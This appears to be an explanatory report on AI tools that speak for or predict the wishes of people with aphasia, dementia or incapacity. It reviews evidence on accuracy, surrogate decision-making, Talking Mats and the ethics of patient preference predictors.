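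The harmless paraphrase scored lower than the two versions that would mislead a nurse. The scores are only rough, since the same list gives 0.92 to a pair of identical sentences, which should score 1. Still, a buyer who hears that an app is "80% accurate" should ask how often it reversed the meaning. Adikari and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use earlier parts of the conversation to reduce it, which works only if somebody has already said something that settles the question.

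Two speech pathologists rated how well 40 of the rebuilt sentences kept their meaning. The average was about 4 out of 5, but the two agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. Similarity was lowest, at 0.75, for people with global aphasia, the most severe type, compared with 0.89 for those with conduction aphasia, who mainly have trouble with the sounds of words. The people who most need help therefore get the least reliable sentences, and they are usually also the least able to spot a mistake.

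Researchers also cannot always be sure what the right answer is. In *Development and Qualitative Evaluation of R-Speak*, Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues (2026) had their own team interpret the answers of 30 AphasiaBank speakers, and note that they could not confirm these interpretations with the speakers. They built the best-performing model into R-Speak, an app for mild to moderate aphasia, and four people used it to answer eight questions about booking a holiday. The four rated its ease of use 75 out of 100 on average. They wanted it to be faster and more accurate, and suggested letting users edit an answer, record it again or choose between two versions. Speech therapists who saw the app were more cautious. One said that users would have to "self-monitor the output and say whether it's right or wrong", which is demanding for a person with a language disorder.

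### Checking words with pictures

Mao and colleagues tried a way around this requirement. Eight people with aphasia tested four prototypes. One drew a picture of its interpretation of what the person had said and asked whether it was right. If the person said no, it offered three alternatives, each with a picture. When one woman said "Sunday", it drew an ice-cream sundae. She was pleased, because she would not otherwise have known that a listener could misunderstand her. She found the extra steps tiring but thought them necessary.

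Pictures are good at exposing a wrong noun but much worse at showing "not", "yesterday" or "if". A picture of a restaurant would look the same whether the woman wanted to book a table or cancel one. The image generator also made mistakes, such as producing a picnic in a meadow for a request about a Sunday restaurant brunch, which could lead someone to reject a message that the software had understood. Because the researchers operated the software for the participants over video calls, the study does not show whether people could use it alone.

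Another prototype required more input from the user before it wrote anything. The user chose whether the message was a request, a question or a statement, then entered two to four keywords for who, what, when and where. The app read out three possible sentences. The extra input removes some of the guesswork, although "request, tablets, tomorrow" could still mean starting or stopping them. A man who normally answers in single words reacted to his first full sentence with "Beautiful... Great sentence". His delight is a good reason to keep developing the app, but also to be careful, because someone who has waited years to speak in sentences may accept one that is not quite what they meant.

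### AI for people with dementia

Software for people with dementia is least risky when it gives them something to talk about. CIRCA, which researchers in Scotland developed in the early 2000s, shows old photographs, songs and film clips on a touchscreen for a person with dementia and a carer to explore together. It does not use generative AI. In small studies, its developers found that people with dementia took more part in choosing the subject than in ordinary reminiscence sessions. An AI version could pick material to suit the person's life, and would be just as safe if it only suggested subjects and let the person do the talking.

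A memory aid answers questions such as "When is my daughter coming?" as often as necessary. It would probably do less to help people express their wishes, since Kinchin and colleagues found few errors of recall. But their participants were well enough to consent to the research, and memory may matter more as dementia progresses. Rewording abstract questions as concrete ones might help more. Memory aids can also distort the evidence of a person's wishes. If a device tells a man each morning that he enjoyed his visit to a care home, he may only be repeating the device when he says so in the afternoon.

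The riskiest use of these systems is to compose answers for the person. To test such a system, researchers would have to switch it off, ask the person the same questions with pictures, and compare the answers. Kinchin and colleagues' study did not involve AI, and nor did the only randomised trial of Talking Mats, a picture-based method for people with dementia, so neither is evidence that such a system works. Buyers should ask the maker for trial results and, if there are none, treat the device's statements as guesses.

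### When relatives supply the answers

A program that speaks for someone needs information about them, and relatives are the obvious source, but their accounts differ consistently from the person's own. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which people with dementia and their carers, mostly relatives, rated the person's quality of life on the same questionnaire. Carers usually gave lower ratings. On the most widely used questionnaire, scored from 13 to 52, people with dementia rated their own quality of life at about 35 on average, and carers rated it at about 30.

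The size of the gap depended on how the request was worded. It averaged 0.53 standard deviations when carers gave their own opinion and 0.25 when researchers asked them to answer as the person would. In severe dementia, the gap for carers' own opinions was about 1.3, though this comes from only four comparisons.

Some carers guess too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel out in an average, so halving the average gap does not make a relative a good guide to one particular person. Engel and colleagues also pooled a measure of agreement between each person and their carer, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. Agreement was 0.26 when carers gave their own view and 0.36 when they tried to answer as the person would.

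One explanation, given in *Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia*, is that people with dementia tend to compare themselves with others their age, while carers compare them with how they used to be. A daughter who remembers her father running a business sees a loss, while he sees that he can still get to the shops and his neighbour can't. The person isn't always right either, as some of Kinchin and colleagues' participants rated themselves as independent although they needed a lot of help. They may have been wrong about how much help they needed, but their ratings may still accurately reflect how they felt.

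A model built from relatives' accounts will reproduce the gap between those accounts and the person's own views. Adding more stories from the same relatives will not close the gap, and may make the model's answers sound more convincing. Whoever collects the material should ask relatives what the person would say, record this separately from the relatives' own opinions, and label any resulting message as a relative's account.

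### Checking an answer

When people cannot reliably check wording, someone else has to check their answer in several ways. The AI suggestions should be off, and the questioner should preferably have nothing to gain from a particular answer. On its website, aphasia.ca, the Aphasia Institute advises listeners to begin with "So let me make sure I understand", then repeat the message slowly with gestures or written key words.

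| Check | Example | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Short paraphrase, one point at a time | "You want to move house." | A long sentence the person only partly followed |
| Pictures or objects | Photographs of both places | A misheard word, or a "yes" that should have been "no" |
| The question reversed | "Do you want to stay where you are?" | Saying yes to everything |
| Two choices, then the same two in the other order | "Here or there?", then "There or here?" | Choosing whichever came last |
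| The same questions on another day | Morning instead of evening, with a different questioner | Tiredness, low mood or the wish to please one person |

A hypothetical example shows why reversing the question helps. Suppose an app's sentences are right 70% of the time, and its user says yes to 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. When she accepts a sentence, the chance that it is right rises only from 70% to 73%. If she then says no to the opposite sentence, the chance rises to 92%. But she will say yes to both about three times in four, which leaves the chance at 70%.

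Contradictory answers should go into the record as "unknown". Counting the most recent answer, the most frequent one or the one the family expected treats confusion as a decision. The record should include each question, each answer and the date, because "unknown" can mean that the person did not understand, has mixed feelings or has changed their mind. Nobody should ask a language model to resolve the contradiction, since it would probably produce a single confident statement.

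If a person keeps saying yes to both versions of a question, easier questions will help more than repetition. The abstract on acquiescence reports that people with intellectual disabilities were less likely to say yes automatically when offered two choices instead of a yes-or-no question, and that pictures made them less likely to pick the second choice. Specialists interviewed for *Methods and approaches for enhancing communication with people with moderate-to-severe dementia* consistently recommended using pictures and objects to find out the personal opinions of people at this stage.

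### Talking Mats

Talking Mats, a method developed by researchers at the University of Stirling in Scotland, combines several of these checks. According to *TalkingMats as a decision aid to promote involvement in choice and decision-making*, the listener lays picture cards on a textured mat. One card shows the topic, such as daily life at home, and a row of symbols along the top forms a scale, for example from "like" to "don't like". The listener hands over cards one at a time for options such as cooking, washing or seeing friends, and the person puts each one under the part of the scale that matches their feelings.

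When a person answers by sorting cards under "like" and "don't like", the cards stay in view, so the person does not have to hold a question in mind. Refusing takes no more effort than agreeing. But the listener still chooses the cards, and a wish without a card may never come up.

Early studies of the mats were small but encouraging. *Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences*, a review, reports that the mats helped people communicate better than other methods did, and that researchers had used them with people with severe dementia in care homes. *Shared decision-making for people living with dementia in extended care settings* summarises a study of 18 people with dementia and their carers. Discussions with the mats left participants more satisfied, but the carers felt significantly more involved than the people with dementia did.

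The first randomised trial of Talking Mats found no benefit. Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson (2026), in *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia*, assigned 101 people receiving home care in Sweden to planning conversations with or without the mats. A researcher then read out questions about how involved and satisfied they felt. After the first conversation, involvement averaged 3.8 out of 4 with the mats and 3.6 without, and satisfaction averaged 5.1 out of 7 with the mats and 5.2 without. None of the differences was statistically significant.

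The trial could easily have missed a benefit. Scores were near the top of the involvement scale in both groups, leaving little room for improvement. The same staff held both kinds of conversation, so their training with the mats may have improved the ordinary ones. About a quarter of the participants did not complete the questions after the first conversation, and about a third did not complete them after the second. A more basic limitation is that people can feel involved without conveying their wishes accurately, and people who tend to agree may say that they felt involved after any conversation. The trial therefore does not show whether the mats produce more faithful answers. Staff also rated the method less highly after using it than they had straight after training, and care managers thought it unrealistic for a whole assessment.

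### A move to a care home

In an invented case, Maurice is 82, has moderate dementia and lives alone. His daughter Helen thinks he should move to Oakfield, a care home. He uses a tablet app that suggests sentences based on a profile Helen wrote. When a social worker asks him about the move, the app suggests "I'd be happy at Oakfield. I'd like the company," and Maurice taps "accept".

The social worker switches off the suggestions and comes back the next morning, when Helen is out. She puts a photograph of Oakfield on the table and asks, "Do you want to live here?" Maurice says yes. She replaces it with a photograph of his house and asks, "Do you want to stay here?" He says yes again. She then puts both photographs down and asks, "Your house or Oakfield?", and he points to Oakfield. When she asks, "Oakfield or your house?", he points to his house. She writes "unknown" next to the question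 about moving and notes that he chose the last option both times.

Moving is a large, abstract question for someone who has spent an hour at Oakfield, so she breaks it into smaller ones. Using Talking Mats, she asks about the garden, his dog, eating with other people, help with washing, and being alone at night. Two days later she asks again with the cards in a different order. Both times he puts the garden and the dog under "like" and being alone at night under "don't like". He puts eating with other people under "like" the first time and "don't like" the second, so his preference on that is unknown as well.

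The record of Maurice's views now shows that he wants his garden and his dog, dislikes being alone at night, and has not given a consistent answer about moving. It leaves out the app's sentence about company, because the app could have generated that sentence from Helen's profile without any input from him. His answers also suggest options that the original question left out, such as a carer who stays overnight or a care home that accepts dogs. If the assessment shows that he lacks the capacity to decide about moving, his surrogate will have these answers to work with.

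### Earlier wishes and present ones

Suppose that Helen then finds an email from 2012 in which Maurice wrote that he would never live in a care home. Philosophers have argued for three decades about how much weight such a statement should have, usually discussing the case of a woman named Margo. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her regularly, described her in a medical journal in 1991. She was 54 and had Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and painted the same simple shapes over and over. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

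Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He imagined that while she was well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin argued that respecting her autonomy means following the document. People have an interest in pleasant experiences, but they also have what he called critical interests, which are their convictions about what makes their life as a whole good. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by those convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so the last decisions she made while she was able to still apply. Dworkin accepted that we might find it unbearable to let a happy woman die and might have other reasons to treat her, but he thought that treating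 her would violate her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people live by a life plan, since many take things as they come and care a great deal about everyday pleasures. She added that someone who signs a document refusing future treatment may know little about living with dementia. Healthy people can change their minds as they learn more, but Margo no longer can. Her memories and personality may even have changed so much that the document is closer to an instruction from somebody else. Dresser concluded that carers should go by Margo's present interests and give her the antibiotics.

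Philosophers disagree about whether a person's convictions should still guide decisions about them once they can no longer hold those convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska argued for a middle position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). Many people with dementia cannot plan a life but can still value things, not just want them. A woman who is ashamed of having been unkind, for instance, still cares about what sort of person she is. Jaworska held that others should respect the person's current values and help the person act on them.

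On Dworkin's view, a system built from a person's old messages could be useful, but only for finding considered convictions. Maurice's email might count as one, particularly if he had said the same thing to several people over the years, but a joke to a friend about "being shot before I end up in a home" would not. The system should show the original words with their date and context, because a paraphrase in the present tense would make a remark from 2012 look like a decision made today.

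On Dresser's view, the same system reports the wishes of someone whose circumstances and knowledge differed from Maurice's now, and those wishes should not outweigh what he currently enjoys or dreads. His old messages could still help people understand what he is trying to communicate. If he keeps saying "the boat", a search of his emails might show that he means his brother's cottage.

Whichever view Helen finds more convincing, she needs to see the 2012 email and this week's Talking Mats results separately. A chatbot that blended them into one reply in Maurice's voice would hide the conflict she has to think about.

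## Predicting an incapacitated patient's treatment choice

Maurice could still sort cards under "like" and "don't like". If he were unconscious in intensive care, he could not answer, and his daughter Helen might have to decide about his treatment. Under substituted judgment, she would have to predict what he would choose. Relatives have done poorly enough at such predictions in studies that some ethicists and doctors want a computer to help.

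### How well relatives predict

Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate chose correctly, so researchers study patients who can still answer. The patients read about situations in which they would be unable to decide and say whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Their surrogates separately guess what they said. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, cannot breathe without a machine and is unlikely to wake up.

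David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's treatment choice 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not. In several studies, doctors did worse than relatives.

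Surrogates' accuracy varies widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a median of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. In one of its studies, 60 surrogates averaged 63%, with a range of 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. The review also includes evidence that conversation improves accuracy. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average, and in a 1997 study surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher.

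*I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, interprets the same literature more pessimistically, concluding that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, a family talk could make Helen more confident but no more accurate. Discussing the actual choices and recording what the patient says seems more likely to help than a general conversation.

Some errors come from relatives' own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment. Carers' low ratings of life with dementia suggest that a relative may sincerely refuse treatment the patient would have accepted.

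### Predicting from similar patients

The simplest method is to predict that every patient would make the most common choice. *Ethical Issues in the Potential Use of Predictors of Patient Preferences* cites a 2000 study by Smucker and colleagues, which found that this method predicted elderly patients' choices as well as their chosen surrogates did.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, proposed a rule for predicting whether an incapacitated patient would want life-saving treatment. They based it on surveys showing that most Americans consider being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate no better than death. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicted that patients would want treatment if it gave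 them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it.

The researchers applied the rule to published scenarios in which they knew both what patients wanted and how often surrogates had been right. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Many of the scenarios involved the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as comas and CPR, which probably made them easier and raised the surrogates' accuracy above its usual 68%. The rule and the surrogates may also have been wrong about different patients. The rule is wrong about everyone with unusual wishes, while a daughter may know that her father has them.

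In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would begin with large surveys in which people report their age, education, religion, health, values and experience of illness, and say which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient could not decide, a doctor would enter the patient's details and condition, and the program would return the probability that the patient would want a given treatment.

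Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, the program would predict that he would probably refuse them. That prediction would be wrong for about one in ten such men.

Shalowitz and colleagues suggest three ways to use the prediction. The surrogate could consider it when making the decision, or it could replace the surrogate. People could also choose between these two options beforehand in an advance directive, a document that sets out their wishes for future care.

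### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics objected that a man's schooling and religion are not his reasons for refusing antibiotics. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a predictor that learns from the individual. Developers would fine-tune an existing large language model by continuing its training on a smaller set of texts by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, past treatment decisions and answers to interviews. Tobias Weinberg trained a model on his own messages in much the same way, but to suggest his next words.

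A doctor or surrogate would then describe the medical situation and ask the program what the patient would choose. The program could also give a reason for its answer. In a 2026 defence of the idea, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp and colleagues imagine the program citing an email that a man called John sent a friend on 6 June 1990. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as the friend's father was after a stroke.

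Developers choose how much of the model to adjust and for how long, and these choices determine whether the patient's texts or the original training data have more influence on the answer. Starke and Jox, two of the proposal's critics, worry that the model could default to the most common view in the original data, even if the patient held the opposite one. The speech decoder had a similar fault when it had little brain signal to work with, and a patient may have written thousands of emails without mentioning ventilators.

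Testers can check for this by running the model without the patient's texts and seeing whether the prediction changes, just as they can run a communication aid without its user. Earp and colleagues consider the problem technical and solvable, and say that building and testing such a system is the way to settle it.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalized predictor is unnecessary if the patient left a clear statement about treatment, because a relative can read it, and that if the patient left nothing relevant, training on the rest of their writing will not help. This is persuasive in those two cases, but many patients left indirect evidence, such as how they weighed the risks of earlier operations. A clear statement can also be hard to find. A program that searched 30 years of emails and returned the three that mention life support, with their dates, would be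 useful to Helen even if it predicted nothing.

### What a percentage can hide

Suppose a hospital has 100 incapacitated patients, of whom 80 would refuse CPR and 20 would want it. The table compares three invented programs.

| Program | Right about the 80 who would refuse | Right about the 20 who want CPR | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts refusal | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Model A | 76 | 9 | 85% |
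| Model B | 66 | 17 | 83% |

The first program scores 80% without using any information about the patients, but it is wrong about every patient who wants CPR. Model A has the best overall score but is wrong about 11 (55%) of the 20 patients who want CPR. It predicts refusal for 87 patients, and about one in eight of those predictions is wrong. Model B makes more mistakes in total than Model A but is wrong about only three of the 20.

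Model B is better if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that wrongly predicting refusal is the worse error, because a death without CPR cannot be reversed, while doctors and relatives can still review a wrong decision to treat. He proposes training models with a heavier penalty for wrongly predicting refusal.

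A simple calculation shows how the penalty changes the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse CPR, and suppose that withholding it from someone who wants it is *c* times as bad as giving it to someone who does not. Withholding has an expected cost of *c* × (1 − *p*), and attempting CPR has an expected cost of *p*. Withholding therefore costs less only when:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + 1)

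If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability of refusal above 50% is enough to withhold CPR. If wrongly withholding CPR is nine times as bad as wrongly giving it, the probability has to be above 90%. Model A's predictions of refusal are right 87% of the time, which is too low for that threshold, while Model B's are right 96% of the time, which is high enough. The value of *c*, how many times as bad wrongly withholding CPR is, is a moral judgment, and patients differ about it. Someone who fears surviving with severe brain damage more than dying might set it below one, so people willing to let a predictor influence their care should say beforehand which mistake they would rather risk.

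Human surrogates can also be accurate overall while missing most of the patients who hold the less common preference. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 surrogates predicted whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug over no treatment, and 96% were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates identified only one of the five who did not. Predicting "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates were right 87% of the time but identified only two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure.

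That study also reports kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, given how often each person says yes or no. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across four scenarios, even though raw agreement averaged 76.5%. This may be why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance. That claim fits these stroke scenarios, but the 68% average from 2006 cannot confirm it for surrogates in general, because it does not show how they did with patients whose wishes were unusual.

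Mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. Ahmad points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which instruct staff not to attempt CPR. A model trained on those orders would learn to predict preferences partly from race. The difference may reflect what patients want, or mistrust of hospitals and poor conversations with doctors. Forcing the model to predict refusal equally often for every group would override any real difference in wishes. Ahmad wants hospitals to find out why the rates differ before they adjust anything, and to check error rates in overlapping groups, such as older Black women.

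### Tests on simulated patients

Early experiments with language models had no real patients' choices to compare the models' answers with. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (Nolan, Balch and colleagues, 2024) used scenarios about 50 imaginary patients who could not decide for themselves and needed treatment soon. The researchers wrote five descriptions of each patient's values, in formats that included numerical rankings, questionnaires and short stories. The model had to identify the treatment under discussion and then recommend what to do. It identified the treatment correctly in 44 scenarios (88%).

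Three experts rated the recommendations, giving them an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. Scores were highest when the values were given as short, free-text narratives.

The ratings show that the model could make sensible recommendations from a description, but not that it could predict a patient's choice, because the patients were imaginary and never made one. Even with real patients, a judge can only say whether a recommendation fits the patient's file. Two people may both write that they value independence, yet one may refuse a ventilator while the other accepts it for a month in the hope of getting home. An expert could fairly give either recommendation 5 out of 5 for either patient.

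Comparing models with doctors has the same weakness. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* tested three language models on 44 invented yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy and used a panel of physicians as the standard. This may be a reasonable test of whether a model knows medical ethics, but doctors are bad at predicting what their own patients want.

In *Can a Chatbot Be a Medical Surrogate?* (2025), Harshe, Goodman and Agarwal asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether a chatbot could be a patient's surrogate. Four rejected the idea and the fifth changed the subject, according to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test*. When the researchers described a patient with no surrogate and asked about withdrawing care, all five said that nobody should rely on AI alone.

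Kenneth Goodman, the ethicist on the team, was more open to the idea than the chatbots were. He thought a chatbot might qualify if it could convey the patient's likely wishes without adding its own opinion. The chatbots' refusals are weak evidence of whether they could do that, because their developers train them to be cautious about medical decisions, and whether a program accepts a job doesn't show how well it would do it.

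### Tests against people's own answers

A better test hides a person's answer from the program, then compares the program's prediction with it. Georg Starke, one of the critics of the personalized design, and his colleagues did this in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used a survey of ageing in which 1,811 people in Switzerland had said whether they would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. The team trained one model on demographic facts, one on information that health records usually contain, and one on richer details of each person's preferences. They used cross-validation, splitting the people into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each group had been tested once.

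Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models beat the participants' own partners. This comparison is the most valuable result because the models and partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. The 68% from 2006 is a much weaker comparison because those studies used different patients and scenarios. As the table of invented programs shows, a hospital would also need to know how accurate it would have been to always predict the majority answer in this sample, and how often the models were right about people who gave the minority answer.

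The survey question limits what the result means, because someone well enough to answer it may want CPR "if my heart stopped" but not after a massive stroke. A predictor for intensive care would need people's answers about particular conditions.

A smaller study tested the personalized design. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train a program built on GPT-4o to decide about CPR for them. The program was then tested on five scenarios, ranging in severity from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing about what to do. Its decisions matched the participants' own 86.7% of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions.

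Agreement was easy to achieve partly because few people would refuse CPR during a treatable infection, so a program that followed common sense would match most of them. The participants had also just told the program their preferences, so it only had to apply recent statements to a new case. Helen would need a much harder prediction, based on emails that Maurice wrote years ago for other reasons. The study better supports using AI while people can still correct it. Ballantyne and Style, in a commentary that Earp and colleagues discuss, suggest that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve. The directive would then be the person's own statement instead of a guess, provided they really check it.

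Other research suggests that simulated people are too much alike. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) had language models answer a questionnaire about distrust of the health care system as particular people. The models reproduced broad differences by age and gender, but their answers varied much less than those of real people, avoided the extremes, and captured few of the finer differences between individuals. A predictor with this fault would do worst for patients with the strongest views, such as someone who distrusts hospitals and would refuse almost all treatment.

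Earp and colleagues take encouragement from a study in which a language model used interviews with particular people to answer as they would. The study reported that the model predicted their attitudes and values about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show that this carries over to medical choices.

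### When people change their minds

People's answers change, which limits how accurately any program can predict them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life preferences, which found that most patients' preferences stayed stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. If 30 of 100 people gave a different yes-or-no answer a year later, a program that memorised the first answers would score 70% against the second ones. A score of about 70% could therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how consistently people answer that question over that period. Researchers could measure this consistency by asking participants twice, and publish it beside the model's score.

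People's stated treatment preferences change for different reasons over two weeks than over two years. Someone whose answer changes within two weeks may never have settled on a view, and the predictor should then report that the preference is uncertain. After a year of cancer treatment, a person may answer differently because they have learned what treatment is like, which makes the older answer out of date. Ahmad calls presenting old values as current the "frozen self" error, and recommends dating every statement and updating the model as people revise their wishes.

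Advance directives have this problem too. Sim and colleagues note that many people don't know they can change such documents, and that clinicians often cannot obtain forms completed elsewhere. Earp and colleagues see an advantage for predictors here, because a model could include what the patient wrote last month, whereas a directive may be many years old. But a recent remark deserves more weight only if the person meant it seriously. A despairing message sent the night after a diagnosis may be a worse guide than a calm one from the year before. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether earlier wishes should bind someone who now seems to want something else, and a more accurate predictor would not resolve that dispute.

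Nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because the patient cannot confirm it and may die if doctors withhold treatment. Even patients who recover may want something different than they did before, because the illness may have changed them. Earp and colleagues propose studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would ask these patients what they want while they can still answer, give the predictor only information from before then, and ask the patients again if they recover.

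### Does a prediction respect the patient?

A correct prediction that a patient would accept an operation is not the patient's consent. Supporters of predictors can accept this, because a surrogate's guess is not the patient's consent either. They claim that a better guess serves the patient's autonomy better. What legal force a prediction has, if any, is a separate question.

Some critics think an accurate guess can still fail to respect Maurice. On their view, respecting him means acting on his own values and reasons, and a statistical model only shows what people who write as he did tend to choose. Starke and Jox argue that understanding a patient's reasons depends on a rich shared history with that person. Helen knows that her father hated hospitals after her mother's long illness, and can ask herself whether that would matter now.

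Earp and colleagues reply that doctors mainly need to know what the patient would choose. If Grandpa would refuse treatment in a deep coma, it helps to know this even if nobody understands why. They add that relatives who share a history with the patient still often guess wrong, and that a program can produce reasons, such as John's email, for people to evaluate.

The reply works better for evidence than for reasoning. Helen can check whether an email exists, who received it and what came before it, but not whether it led the program to its answer, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it made the prediction. A predictor should therefore show its sources, and Helen should judge them herself instead of accepting its argument about them.

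Other critics, Rzepinski and colleagues, say that a system acting on a patient's personality profile should be certain to match the patient's wishes. No relative could act as a surrogate under this standard, and few medical decisions would meet it. Earp and colleagues are right to reject it. Biller-Andorno and colleagues more reasonably say that a predictor should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgment or settle their disputes. A lower standard might be enough for a patient with no relatives or friends. Six of the 15 participants in Singapore could not name a trusted person to decide for them.

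### Social media and hospital records

Critics of the personalized predictor point out that people present a selective version of their lives on social media and hold back opinions for fear of criticism. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a patient, Ms. P, whose relatives doubt that dialysis would help her. An algorithm recommends it based on her Facebook posts from three years earlier. Her family knows that she liked to appear happy to her friends, and may have seen her quality of life decline since she wrote them.

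Earp and colleagues reply that some people are more open online than face to face, and that formal planning has similar distortions. A woman discussing her future care in front of her children may stress family and say little about her wish for freedom. They would also let people choose which sources a predictor may use, and run the model on a local computer so that private emails stay there. These two measures address the privacy objection better than the accuracy one. The best protection against misleading posts is a recorded interview about illness and treatment, held while the person can still give one.

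Medical records may also not show what a patient wanted. According to a BMJ blog post, a team planning a resuscitation predictor with a university hospital had to decide whether to predict the resuscitation status a patient had on file or the one the patient would have wanted. The status on file is easy to find, but a doctor or relative may have chosen it. Bioethics Today similarly notes that surrogates' decisions contain the errors that predictors are supposed to correct. A model trained on those decisions could score well by reproducing the errors. A predictor should therefore be accepted only if it was trained on patients' own answers.

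### What relatives would do with a prediction

Relatives who have made these decisions are interested in help but want to remain in charge. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates from four US hospitals, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many felt that the surrogate should determine how to make the decision, rather than the patient's preferences. Some also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

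Supporters expect a prediction to relieve relatives of some of the burden. Agreement with the program might well comfort Helen. Disagreement could make things worse, as Bioethics Today argues in the case of Ms. P, because the family then has to explain to itself why it is overruling a program that is supposed to speak for their mother. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who works on the personalized predictor, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that "The AI need not be followed blindly". This is sound advice, but a tired relative may find it easier to defer, especially when the prediction comes with a figure such as 87%.

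It could help if Helen wrote down what she thinks her father would choose, and why, before she sees the prediction. If the two differ, the doctor can ask what each is based on. Helen may have information the program lacks, such as a promise Maurice made to his brother, or the program may have used a letter she had never seen. The display should also give the error rate in words, for example "about one in eight patients with this result would want CPR", and show clearly when the patient's own texts contain nothing relevant. If the hospital would benefit financially from one answer, somebody independent should choose and check the program.

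### Predictions as one part of best interests

The five surrogates who based their decisions on the patient's best interests saw no use for a predictor. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) proposes using predictors in such decisions, where the patient's wishes count alongside pain, the chance of recovery and the burden of treatment.

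A finding that Maurice would probably refuse a feeding tube nearly settles the matter under substituted judgment, but under best interests it is one consideration among several, so a mistaken prediction can do less harm. The best-interests standard also avoids presenting the program's output as his decision, which weakens the objection about consent. If treatment would be painful and unlikely to work, even a moderately reliable sign that he would not want it adds to the case against it. But if treatment is simple and likely to restore him to the life he enjoyed, a predicted 70% chance that he would refuse is a weak reason to let him die.

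A drawback of the proposal is that the result depends on how much weight the decision-maker gives the prediction. Two doctors could see the same 70% prediction and reach opposite decisions, and each could say that the patient's wishes had counted. The decision-maker should therefore record the prediction, the other factors they considered, and whether the decision would have been different without the prediction.

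### Research in hospitals

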